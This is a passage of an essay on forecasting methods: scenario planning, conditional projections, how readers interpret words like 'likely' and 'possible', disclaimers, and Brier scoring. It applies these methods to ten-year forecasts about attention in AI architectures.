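A scenario is a single path through such a tree, usually with no probability attached. The writer chooses some driving forces, such as memory prices or the length of texts, and works out how events could unfold from them. The writer claims only that the story is possible and internally consistent.

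The US National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* traces the formal scenario method to the RAND Corporation early in the cold war, when Herman Kahn used scenarios there to think through nuclear deterrence. Although Kahn thought a future without surprises was quite improbable, he often started from a "surprise-free" scenario and then departed from it.

Pierre Wack and his colleagues brought the method to the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Wack recalled in the Harvard Business Review in 1985 that their first attempt combined the obvious uncertainties and gave managers nothing to act on. The team then tried to separate what was already settled from what was still uncertain. Demand for oil was growing fast, and some exporting countries had little reason to pump more because they already earned more than they could spend. Wack argued that business could continue as usual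 only if three miracles happened at once. By early 1973, Shell's managers had seen scenarios in which the oil price rose sharply. War broke out in the Middle East that October, and the price roughly quadrupled within a few months.

Shell's success made scenario planning famous, but it is weak evidence that the method works. Most of the account comes from the planners themselves, and nobody has counted the companies that wrote scenarios and were still surprised by events. Wack's team had also analysed what the oil exporters wanted, and that analysis might have helped Shell just as much in an ordinary report.

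Planners can also start from an imagined future and work backwards, which the National Academies call backcasting. They look for signposts, early events that would show the world is heading that way. For leading models to work without attention in 2036, a developer might have to train a very large attention-free model by 2031, and the software for serving it cheaply to many users might have to exist by 2033. If neither has happened by those dates, planners can give the scenario less weight.

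### Choices that hold up across several futures

Planners use scenarios mainly to test decisions. Suppose a company has to choose now what kind of AI chip to sell in the 2030s. The table gives its profit, in invented units, for three chips in three futures:

| Chip | Full attention persists | Hybrids lead | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built only for attention | 100 | 40 | −50 |
| General-purpose | 70 | 70 | 60 |
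| Built only for recurrent layers | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The company could choose the chip with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a chip's profit and the best profit available in the same future. The attention chip's largest regret is 150, in the future without attention. The recurrent chip's is 90 and the general-purpose chip's is 40, so by this rule the company would choose the general-purpose chip. It can make this comparison without knowing how likely each future is.

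But protecting against unlikely futures can reduce average earnings. If the company gave full attention a 90 per cent chance of persisting, hybrids an 8 per cent chance and no attention a 2 per cent chance, the attention chip would earn an average of about 92 and the general-purpose chip about 70. The result also depends on who picks the scenarios, since someone who wanted to sell the general-purpose chip could add another future in which specialised chips fail.

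### Why added detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a scenario can never make it more probable, because the detailed scenario comes true only if the original does too. In the memory example, there is a 29 per cent chance that attention falls to a minority of layers, but only a 20 per cent chance that memory becomes the main limit and attention falls this far. The longer scenario sounds more believable because it includes a reason for the fall.

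The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this in experiments that they published in 1983. They asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, for the probability of certain events in the following year. Some saw only an outcome, and others saw the same outcome together with a possible cause. The researchers also tried the method on 245 students. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

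| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30 per cent (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The professionals who judged a suspension of relations together with an invasion gave it more than three times the probability that others gave a suspension alone. No individual contradicted themselves, since each person saw only one version. Perhaps the invasion reminded people of a route to a suspension that the others had overlooked. If so, the scenario was useful, but as a reason to raise the overall probability of a suspension, whatever its cause.

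A reminder can't explain every result. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 other students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Although the students saw both options, 58 per cent chose the second. When the age was that of an unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29 per cent, so the causal link between age and heart attacks seems to have produced about half of the errors.

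Some people may have understood "probable" to mean something like "plausible", so the researchers avoided the word and asked which sequence people would rather bet on when rolling a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 59 people, 63 per cent preferred red-green-red-red-red-green to the same sequence without the final green. The shorter sequence is always the better bet because it appears whenever the longer one does.

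Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but "highly misleading" as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also pointed out that people underrate outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Attention, for example, could be displaced because of a memory shortage, a new kind of chip, a discovery by an AI system or something nobody has thought of. A planner who writes only the memory-shortage scenario may overrate it and underrate the overall chance that attention is displaced.

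*AI 2027* gives dates and reasons for a company's switch to reasoning in vectors. These details make the scenario easier to check and more persuasive, but also less likely to come true as written. A story with six steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, has a 26 per cent chance of happening in full.

### Projections and predictions

Climate scientists face a similar difficulty, because future temperatures depend on political and economic choices that climate models cannot predict. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) therefore distinguishes a climate prediction, which estimates what the climate will do, from a projection, which estimates how it would respond to an assumed path of emissions.

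In its 2021 report, the panel gave a best estimate of 1.4 °C of warming by the end of this century, compared with the late nineteenth century, on the lowest emissions path and 4.4 °C on the highest. These conditional forecasts don't conflict, because each assumes a different emissions path. The panel did not say how likely each path was.

A fair test of a climate projection has to correct for any difference between assumed and actual emissions. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures. Ten agreed with the observed temperatures, and 14 did after the researchers corrected for differences in greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate. The second count is the better measure of the climate models, because emissions were an assumption fed into them.

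People mistake a scenario for a prediction when they forget its condition. Many papers and news reports described one very high emissions path, called RCP8.5, as "business as usual", which made its projections sound like predictions. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in 2001 that if experts don't attach probabilities to their scenarios, readers will make up their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped develop the IPCC's scenarios, replied that there is no sound way to assign probabilities to human choices that far ahead. Both points seem partly right, so a scenario's author has to choose between giving an unreliable probability and letting readers guess one.

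Forecasters can make something like a projection for architectures. If the texts that people give to models double in length every year for ten years, a full attention layer will need to compute 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as many scores per text. This is the kind of conditional prediction that Popper allowed, but it covers only the amount of computation. Climate scientists can use physics to calculate temperature from emissions, but nobody has equations for predicting which layers developers will choose based on the amount of computation.

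### Directional forecasts

A directional forecast can be reliable even when the size of the change is very uncertain. Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar modules allow a wide range of prices in ten years, but if the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 93 per cent chance that the price will be lower than today's, or 86 per cent with their wider error bands.

People already record prices, but the claim "attention is on the way out" gives a direction without a quantity. It could refer to attention's share of models, layers, computation or users. The claim becomes a forecast only when it specifies something that people can measure both today and on a stated future date.

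One such quantity is the average share of attention layers in leading open-weight models. Of the eleven in Tan and colleagues' sample from September 2026, six have some form of attention in every layer and five are hybrids that have it in about a quarter of their layers, for an average of (6 + 5 × 0.25)/11, or 66 per cent. If only full attention over the whole text counts, the average is between 20 and 43 per cent. These two measures can move in opposite directions. If all five hybrids switched to sparse attention in every layer, the average would rise to 100 per cent by the broader definition and fall by the narrower one.

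The date matters because the direction can reverse. For example, someone who predicted in January 2025 that MiniMax would use less full attention was wrong after nine months and right after seventeen.

A forecast that gives only a direction also comes true however small the change in that direction is. The average of 66 per cent could fall to 59 just because a hybrid replaced K2-Horizon among the eleven, without any developer changing a design. The forecaster can require a minimum change, such as ten percentage points, but this makes the forecast harder to get right. Even then, a correct direction shows little skill by itself, because a coin toss between up and down is right half the time.

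### Three forecasts from a 2026 survey

Technical papers often mix these forms and do little to distinguish them. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, reviews 63 papers on attention and ends with an "Outlook Toward 2030". Rewriting three sentences from that outlook shows what such forecasts need to be checkable. The percentages in the rewritten versions are placeholders, because Singh gives no probabilities.

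Singh forecasts that systems handling texts of 512,000 to a million tokens "will rely on hybrid architectures or sub-quadratic mechanisms" for most of their computation. The forecast has no condition, and its only date is the 2030 in the heading. A mechanism is sub-quadratic if its computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, but people could disagree about which mechanisms qualify. In MiniMax's M3, for example, the work of choosing which blocks to attend to still grows with the square of the length.

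"Most of their computation" is also hard to check. In a three-to-one hybrid reading a million tokens, the few layers with full attention could do most of the work. A count of layers is easier to verify:

> On 31 December 2030, at least eight of the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index that accept 512,000 tokens or more will use full attention over the whole text in fewer than half of their layers, according to their published configuration files (80 per cent probability).

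Ten of the eleven models in Tan and colleagues' sample already pass this layer count, so the rewritten sentence is mostly a prediction that current practice will last. The original wording doesn't make this clear.

Another sentence reads "Attention-SSM hybrid architectures will expand", where SSM stands for state-space model. This is a directional forecast without a quantity. It could mean more papers, more releases or more layers. One checkable version is:

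> Between 31 December 2026 and 31 December 2030, the average share of state-space and linear-attention layers among the layers that move information along the sequence will rise by at least ten percentage points, measured in the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index on each date (60 per cent).

In the September sample this share was about 34 per cent. If only state-space layers count, as Singh's wording suggests, the share was zero, because all five hybrids use linear attention. The author would have to choose one rule and apply it at both dates.

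The remaining sentence is conditional. Singh calls it "one plausible trajectory" that methods which select tokens by their content will increasingly replace fixed patterns, such as sliding windows, by 2030, "if the reported quality margins reproduce under independent evaluation". Those margins come from preprints on two methods, Focus and DashAttention. Singh found no independent reproduction of either. A checkable version needs a test for the condition and a figure for each branch:

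> Two independent research groups may find by the end of 2028 that Focus or DashAttention beats a fixed pattern of equal speed on the same long-text benchmark. If they do, there is a 75 per cent chance that, on 31 December 2030, more of the ten highest-scoring open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index will select tokens by content than by a fixed window. Otherwise the chance is 65 per cent.

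Writing down the second branch shows how much the condition matters. I set the two figures close together because developers rely heavily on their own tests. MiniMax, for example, released M3, which selects blocks of text by content, without waiting for anyone to confirm the results for Focus or DashAttention.

Singh states the condition and explains what would happen if the results failed to hold up. But the paragraph opens with "Adaptive routing will replace fixed sparsity", and quoting only that would make a conditional forecast look unconditional.

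## What readers hear in "may", "could", "likely" and a disclaimer

Readers can attach very different probabilities to the same phrase, even in a forecast whose condition and date are carefully chosen. American intelligence analysts discovered this in March 1951, after judging that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who, like his colleagues, had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all approved the sentence, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

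In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed a CIA plan to land exiles in Cuba and overthrow Fidel Castro. They concluded that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success", according to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. By later accounts, the officer who wrote the phrase meant odds of three to one against success, but a reader could easily take "fair" to mean "good".

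The Joint Chiefs gave the plan a "fair chance" when it called for a landing at Trinidad. People usually tell the story about the later Bay of Pigs landing, which failed in April 1961. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, the fair chance applied only if significant local support developed within the first two days. A number would have made the Chiefs' doubts clearer, though nobody can tell whether it would have changed President Kennedy's decision.

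### Numbers printed beside the words

Kent wanted analysts to use a fixed vocabulary. In his scheme "probable" meant 75 per cent, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93, give or take about 6. Colleagues he called "poets" objected that this gave language a false precision, and he gave up hope of an agreed list. Institutions have since adopted similar scales. These are the ones that the climate panel, the IPCC, used for its 2007 report and that US intelligence agencies use under a directive called ICD 203:

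| Climate panel | Probability | US intelligence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | over 99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | over 90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | over 66% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | under 1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

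An event with a 60 per cent chance is "likely" on the intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the climate panel's. The panel's categories also overlap, since anything above 90 per cent counts as both "likely" and "very likely".

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the panel's words as intended. They recruited 223 volunteers through the University of Illinois and showed them 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the words, and another could open the panel's table of definitions by clicking a button. Two further groups saw a range of numbers beside each word, either the panel's own range or a narrower one inside it. The median estimates were:

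| Term | Panel's definition | No numbers in the sentence | Numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the typical reader did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Printing the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the panel's ranges only from 53 to 41 per cent.

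The test sentences may explain some of the trouble with "unlikely". The researchers had reversed several of the original sentences, so one stated that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". A reader who missed the "not" would have given a high number.

The main result holds beyond Illinois. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's statements as closer to 50 per cent than the panel meant. Putting numbers beside the words again helped, and it also made readings more alike across languages. Budescu also suggests redrawing the categories to match ordinary usage. When his team redrew them using American data and tested them on British and Australian readers, agreement rose from 26 per cent to around 40 per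 cent.

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports (*Verbal probabilities*, 2019). They measured how much the range of probabilities each reader gave a phrase overlapped with the official range. If a reader took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 per cent, the overlap with the official 5 to 20 is 10 points out of a combined 19, or 53 per cent. The average overlap was 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent when the numbers followed in brackets. A table that readers could open raised it only to 39 per cent. Fewer than half of them opened it, but even among those who did, the average overlap was 44 per cent.

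Knowing which country readers come from doesn't seem to help a writer much. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* analysed quiz data in which Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times as high as British ones. The large differences are between individuals, so a writer can't remove them by adjusting the wording for a particular country.

### How people use "can", "possible" and "certain"

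Neither official scale defines "may", "could" or "possible". Teigen and Filkuková (*Can > Will*, 2013) studied what people mean by such words. They asked people which outcome a sentence containing the word should mention, rather than how probable that outcome is.

In four experiments, people saw how some property of a product varied and were asked to write natural sentences about it containing "will" or "can". In one case, laptop batteries had lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours. People wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours, or 2.5, but that it *can* last 3.5. They chose the top of the range for "can" whether the outcome was good or bad. When they added a qualifier, they mostly used "at least" or "about" with "will", and "up to" with "can".

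In a fifth experiment, people who read such sentences took "can" to mean that an outcome was possible, but they also thought it was probable. A listener who hears that a battery can last 3.5 hours may therefore conclude that it probably will, even though speakers had chosen that figure because it was the limit, which few batteries reach.

People may use "possible" for outcomes that are much less likely than readers assume. In *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain*, Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon (2013) gave 50 people similar tasks about batteries, shrinking jeans and a diet. Roughly three-quarters completed "it is possible" with the highest outcome offered and "it is certain" with the lowest. In earlier versions of the battery task, those extremes had each occurred only 5 to 10 per cent of the time. Yet when 43 Norwegian students read that it was possible a battery would last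 three hours, they put the chance at 53 per cent on average. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the students were a different group and hadn't seen any data on the batteries, but the gap is too wide to ignore.

*Verbal Probabilities* (Teigen, Juanchich and Filkukova, 2014) found that listeners are partly aware that speakers pick outcomes near the top of the range. It also found that the extreme can be a small number when the interest is in speed. Someone who writes that the transformer "could be replaced within two years" may be naming the earliest date they can imagine, while a reader takes two years as the writer's estimate.

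In *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen (2025) describes a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. He asked students to complete the sentence "it is possible to win", then asked what it was "almost impossible" to win. Most wrote $1,000 both times.

In another of Teigen's experiments, one forecaster called it possible that the oil price would reach $20, and the other called it "not quite certain". Two-thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told a separate group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds thought the first forecaster had been more right. "Possible" draws attention to the event happening, and "not certain" to its not happening. So a forecaster who writes "may" can expect credit if the event occurs and has an easy defence if it doesn't.

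When "likely" describes an amount, people seem to use it for whatever is most typical, even if the probability is low. Teigen and his colleagues showed people a forecast of highway costs, and 79 per cent called a cost of 100 to 110 million dollars likely, although its probability was only 16 per cent. Few called the top or bottom of the range likely, even where the probability was the same. A forecaster who writes that attention will "likely" make up 20 to 30 per cent of layers in 2036 may mean only that no other band of that width is more probable, but on the climate panel's scale "likely" means more than a 66 per cent chance.

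### A possibility claim that sounds like a forecast

A writer who says "State-space models could replace attention entirely by 2036" may mean only that nothing known in 2026 rules this out. If readers interpret it as they interpret claims about batteries, many will think the chance is closer to even. "Entirely" makes the misreading worse because it describes the most extreme version of the change, which is also the least probable.

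None of these experiments tested forecasts about AI, so we can only guess how large the effect is for forecasts about architectures. Specialists may read such sentences more cautiously than students do, but the CIA board showed that they aren't immune to the effect. Kott and Perconti turned "might" into "will" so that they could score military forecasts.

Kent reserved "possible" for events that are neither certain nor ruled out and for which the analyst can't give odds. He didn't allow modifiers on the word, or on "could", "may" and "might", which he put in the same category. His rule excludes "serious possibility" and "may well". He also warned that listing many trivial possibilities will dull the reader's attention to the important one.

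The rule is sensible for writers, but it depends on readers knowing it, and Kent granted that some would be "numb" to the intended meaning. A writer who wants "could" to carry no probability therefore has to say so: "State-space models could replace attention entirely by 2036. This is a statement about possibility and gives no estimate of probability." A writer who privately thinks the chance is below 5 per cent should give the number.

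### Four things a forecaster can decline to state

Declining to give a probability is one kind of exclusion. A forecaster can also decline to give a date, a mechanism or a complete list of possibilities, and each choice leaves a different claim standing:

| Left out | Example | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | "An attention-free model may lead the open-weight ranking in December 2036." | Only an argument that this was impossible |
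| Date | "Another design will eventually displace the transformer." | No result at any particular date |
| Mechanism | "In December 2036, a leading open-weight model will accept a billion tokens, by whatever design." | No such model on that date |
| Complete list | "Sparse attention, linear hybrids and diffusion models are among the possible successors." | An argument that one of the three cannot succeed |

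Leaving out the mechanism weakens a forecast the least. The forecast about a billion tokens can still be proved wrong, and the forecaster doesn't have to describe a design that nobody has invented yet. Leaving out the date weakens a forecast far more, because its supporters can always ask for more time. Altman's bet that there is another architecture to find has this problem.

A forecast can also mislead, less obviously, by omitting possibilities. Suppose a forecaster gives full attention a 30 per cent chance of leading in 2036, sparse attention 30, and linear hybrids 40. These add up to 100, so the forecaster has given no chance to designs that don't exist yet, even if they mention surprises in the text. An entry for "something else" leaves room for such designs, but people tend to make its probability too low. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues showed people a list of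 reasons why a car might fail to start, with several major causes removed. People moved only a small part of the missing causes' probability to "all other problems".

Readers also confuse exclusions with predictions of the opposite. "I do not predict that attention will disappear by 2036" is compatible with thinking the chance is 5 or 60 per cent. "It is unlikely that attention will disappear by 2036" is a forecast, and it counts against the forecaster if attention does disappear. In conversation, "I don't think it will rain" normally means that it probably won't, and Kent lists "we believe that … not" under "probably not". A safer wording is "This forecast makes no claim either way about whether attention will disappear."

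If the forecaster thinks the event is improbable, "there is a low probability, about 10 per cent" is better than "unlikely". Teigen cites research by Marie Juanchich and colleagues which found that people tend to disregard events described as "unlikely" but to keep considering them when the wording is something like "low probability".

### Why a general disclaimer doesn't cancel a confident text

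Many forecasts open with a disclaimer such as "Nobody can predict the future of AI" and then make a claim such as "By 2032 the leading laboratories will have abandoned attention." Readers can't tell from the disclaimer how much to discount the claim. Taken literally, it would rule out making the claim. Kahn and Wiener created the same problem when they denied that they were predicting but still listed innovations as "very likely".

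A reader may also never see the disclaimer, or may have forgotten it fifty pages later. A newspaper quotation will probably leave it out. The evidence that readers miss or forget disclaimers is indirect, because Wintle's experiment tested a table of definitions, not a disclaimer. But most people didn't keep consulting the table, although it was one click away, and in an earlier climate survey that Wintle and colleagues cite, readers opened the table of definitions about one time in eight.

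US courts have had to deal with disclaimers on forecasts because companies forecast their own profits and investors sue when the forecasts fail. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled on a lawsuit over the bonds that had financed Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The prospectus stated a belief that the casino would earn enough to pay its debts. It also gave specific reasons why the casino might not, including that it had no operating history and would be the largest in Atlantic City. The court upheld the dismissal of the investors' claims, but added that a blanket warning about risk would ordinarily not have been enough.

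Congress wrote a similar protection into the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. A company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if it identified the statement as forward-looking and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements". These warnings must name important factors that could make the results differ materially from the forecast. Standard text that would fit any company's forecast doesn't qualify. Even without such warnings, the Act protects a forecast unless the investor proves that whoever made it actually knew it was false.

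The Act's distinction between meaningful and boilerplate warnings is useful outside court. "Actual developments may differ" would fit any forecast. A meaningful warning, attached to a forecast that attention will survive, might read: "This assumes that the main AI chips of the 2030s will still be built for multiplying large matrices. If chips designed for recurrent layers become cheap and common, the forecast is too high." Readers can check that assumption as the years pass and know which way to adjust the forecast. The Act only determines who can recover money, though, and a company with excellent warnings can still forecast badly. The Act also doesn't protect false statements about the present, such as which architecture a company's current model uses.

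### Progress to 2030 in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the uses and limits of careful language about possibility. The report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than a hundred other experts published in February, treats three courses for AI progress up to 2030 as plausible. Progress could slow or level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent pace. It could also accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Bengio and his colleagues add that current trends are consistent with continued improvement.

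This asserts that the evidence available in early 2026 didn't rule out any of the three. Someone who thought the data centres under construction already ruled out a plateau would disagree with the report, and so would someone who thought a plateau had already begun.

It is much harder to find an outcome that would contradict the report's statement. Zero progress, steady progress and much faster progress all fall within its range. A decline might not, for example if governments forced companies to withdraw their best models, but one could call that a severe slowdown. The causes can't be proved wrong either, because the report offers them only as examples. METR later estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. That fits much faster progress, or perhaps steady progress if 1.9 isn't "dramatic", but a plateau would have fitted the report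 just as well.

The range also doesn't specify which course is most probable, how to measure progress, or where one course ends and the next begins. Readers can't infer anything about architecture from it, because progress could level off under a new design or accelerate with the transformer still in use.

This is a reasonable choice for a document that has to represent experts who disagree, and it tells governments to prepare for all three courses. But someone who reads only that progress "could accelerate dramatically" may take it as a prediction, and someone who reads all three courses may assume they are equally likely. If the experts had named a measure of progress and given the three courses probabilities of, say, 20, 50 and 30 per cent, readers in 2030 could have compared those figures with what happened.

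## Writing and scoring a ten-year statement about AI architecture

Forecasters usually compare probabilities with outcomes using the Brier score. For one yes-or-no forecast, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across their forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

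Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations for the year 2000 show how it works. On the harsher of Muehlhauser's two readings, they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred to arrive, so suppose they gave each one 92.5 per cent. An innovation that arrived scores (1 − 0.925)², or 0.0056, and one that didn't scores 0.925², or 0.8556. About 45 arrived and 55 didn't, so the average is

0.45 × 0.0056 + 0.55 × 0.8556 = 0.473.

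Someone who answered 50 per cent for every item would have scored 0.25, which is much better. On the milder reading, at 65 per cent for each item, the score would be 0.288, which is still worse than 0.25.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters couldn't improve by stating something they didn't believe. Squaring the error achieves this. If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but states p, the score they should expect is

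(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Nothing they state can change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. For someone who believes that rain has a 70 per cent chance, stating 70 gives an expected score of 0.21. Claiming certainty gives 0.30 and retreating to 50 per cent gives 0.25. If the rule used the plain gap between p and o instead of its square, the same person would do best by claiming certainty. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so his own figures are twice as large as modern ones.)

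### Calibration and baselines

A good forecaster should also be well calibrated, meaning that events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts. Rain became more common as the stated chance rose, but the high forecasts were much too high. It rained 7 per cent of the time when forecasters had put the chance below 20 per cent, and only about half the time when they had put it at 80 per cent or more.

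A single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives the example of a general who expects to win a battle and loses. The general may have judged badly or been unlucky, so the usual solution is to look at many such judgements together. This takes more judgements than most people would guess. Out of 20 forecasts at 70 per cent, 14 should come true on average, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster could easily get anywhere from 10 to 18. Scores of 10 and 18 are also the averages for events whose real chances are 50 and 90 per cent. A ten-year statement containing half a dozen forecasts therefore can't establish whether the forecaster is calibrated. The forecaster would also need to make dozens of shorter-term forecasts.

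A forecaster can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything useful. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting gives the example of someone who assigns a 50 per cent chance of heads to each toss of a fair coin. Brier scores from different sets of questions don't compare well either, because some sets are harder than others. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, by October 2025 superforecasters had a score of 0.081 on ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and the language model GPT-4.5 had 0.101. Those two scores can be compared with each other, but not with Kahn and Wiener's 0.473, which came from questions of a different difficulty.

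We can judge whether a forecaster added anything by comparing their score with a baseline on the same questions. For architecture, the simplest baseline is "nothing changes", which gives a 100 per cent chance that whatever is true of today's leading models will still be true on the due date. Suppose a forecaster gives attention an 80 per cent chance of surviving in most leading models. If it survives, the forecaster scores 0.04 and the baseline scores 0. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores 0.64 and the baseline scores 1. On average, the forecaster beats the baseline only if the real chance of change is above 10 per cent.

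A careful forecaster will usually lose to a baseline that assumes no change if architectures change little over the decade, and beat it easily if they change a lot. A baseline that uses past replacement rates is harder to beat because it already allows for change, though estimates of those rates vary widely depending on how replacements are counted.

### Scoring conditions, directions and possibilities

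Forecasters should score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example about whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters put this at 56 per cent if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached 5 per cent of the search market, and at 44 per cent if it didn't. If Bing fell short and Alphabet's value did fall below $1 trillion, only the 44 per cent forecast would count, with a Brier score of (1 − 0.44)², or 0.31. The 56 per cent forecast would be void because Bing hadn't reached 5 per cent.

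An author who also gives the condition a probability of its own has made a forecast that someone can score whatever happens.

Directional forecasts often look more impressive than they are. Suppose someone forecasts whether four quantities will rise or fall, and gets three right. If they had guessed by tossing a coin, there would be 16 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, four with exactly three right and one with all four right. The chance of getting at least three right by luck is therefore 5/16, or 31 per cent, and the chance of getting all four right is 1/16.

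Success rates over longer series can also mislead, because many quantities mostly move in one direction. If memory prices fell in 18 of 20 quarters, someone who predicted a fall every time would be right 90 per cent of the time without any skill. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, proposed a test that allows for this by comparing the success rate with the rate expected by chance, given how often the quantity rose and how often the forecaster predicted a rise.

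Take an invented series of 20 quarters in which prices fell 15 times. The forecaster also said "fall" 15 times and was right in 16 quarters overall. If the forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes, the expected success rate would be

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625,

and not the 0.5 of a coin toss. The test divides the gap between 0.8 and 0.625 by a measure of how much chance alone would make it vary. With the formula in statsmodels, a statistics library for Python, the result is about 2.1. Forecasts without any skill give a result above 1.96 or below −1.96 roughly one time in twenty, so this is moderate evidence of skill. Compared with a coin, 16 out of 20 would have looked much stronger, since tossing one gives 16 or more only about six times in a thousand.

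The test won't help much with a ten-year forecast about layers. Yearly readings would give only ten changes, and a developer who adopts hybrids one year tends to keep them the next, so the changes aren't independent.

A claim that something is possible can't be scored if it gives no probability. In *Challenging Quadratic Attention*, Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues (2025) review the alternatives and ask whether the dominance of attention-only transformers "may soon be challenged, which we consider possible", particularly in specialised fields and on small devices. Even if "soon" and "challenged" were defined, no outcome would count against this claim, because it is compatible with both a 1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance.

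A lower bound gives such a claim some content. "There is at least a 10 per cent chance" contradicts anyone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent, and commits its author to accepting a bet that pays nine to one. If the event happens, that is good evidence for the author, whose view made it at least ten times as likely as the sceptic's did. If it doesn't happen, we learn much less, because that outcome was 90 per cent likely if the chance was exactly 10 per cent and 99 per cent likely on the sceptic's view. To seriously doubt the author's lower bounds, we would need about 30 separate claims of "at least 10 per cent" with no successes, because 0.9³⁰ is about 4 per cent.

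### How experts explain their failures

People learn little from even a precise forecast if its author can explain away every result. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock describes how specialists in world politics reacted when their conditional forecasts succeeded or failed. Those whose forecasts had failed defended them by saying that the conditions hadn't really been met, that an outside shock had interfered, or that the event had nearly happened. For example, people who had expected Soviet hardliners to regain control could point to the coup of August 1991, which collapsed within days.

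Another common defence was that only the timing was wrong, which is how Simon defended his chess forecast. Some experts argued that politics is too unpredictable for any single forecast to mean much, or that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a threat was safer than underestimating it.

These defences can be valid, because an outside shock can ruin a sound forecast and a 10 per cent event has to happen sometimes. But Tetlock found that experts used them selectively. Experts whose forecasts had come true rarely suggested that they had nearly been wrong, or that a lucky shock had rescued them. Those who had been wrong changed their minds much less than they should have, given their own earlier estimates of how strongly each outcome would support or weaken their views.

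All these excuses could come up in a discussion of architecture. Someone who predicts in 2026 that attention will disappear could say in 2036 that chip makers had unfairly favoured it, that a recurrent model had almost reached the top, or that the change was now only two years away. Forecasters can prevent most of these excuses by writing the scoring rules in advance. An event that arrives two years after the deadline then counts as a miss, as do five models when the threshold is six. If the forecast depends on a condition, a separate test for that condition lets others check whether it was met. The forecaster can still plead bad luck, but the stated probability limits how often that excuse is plausible. Someone who gives each of 20 independent events a 95 per cent chance shouldn't need it more than once or twice.

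### Judges for words that change meaning

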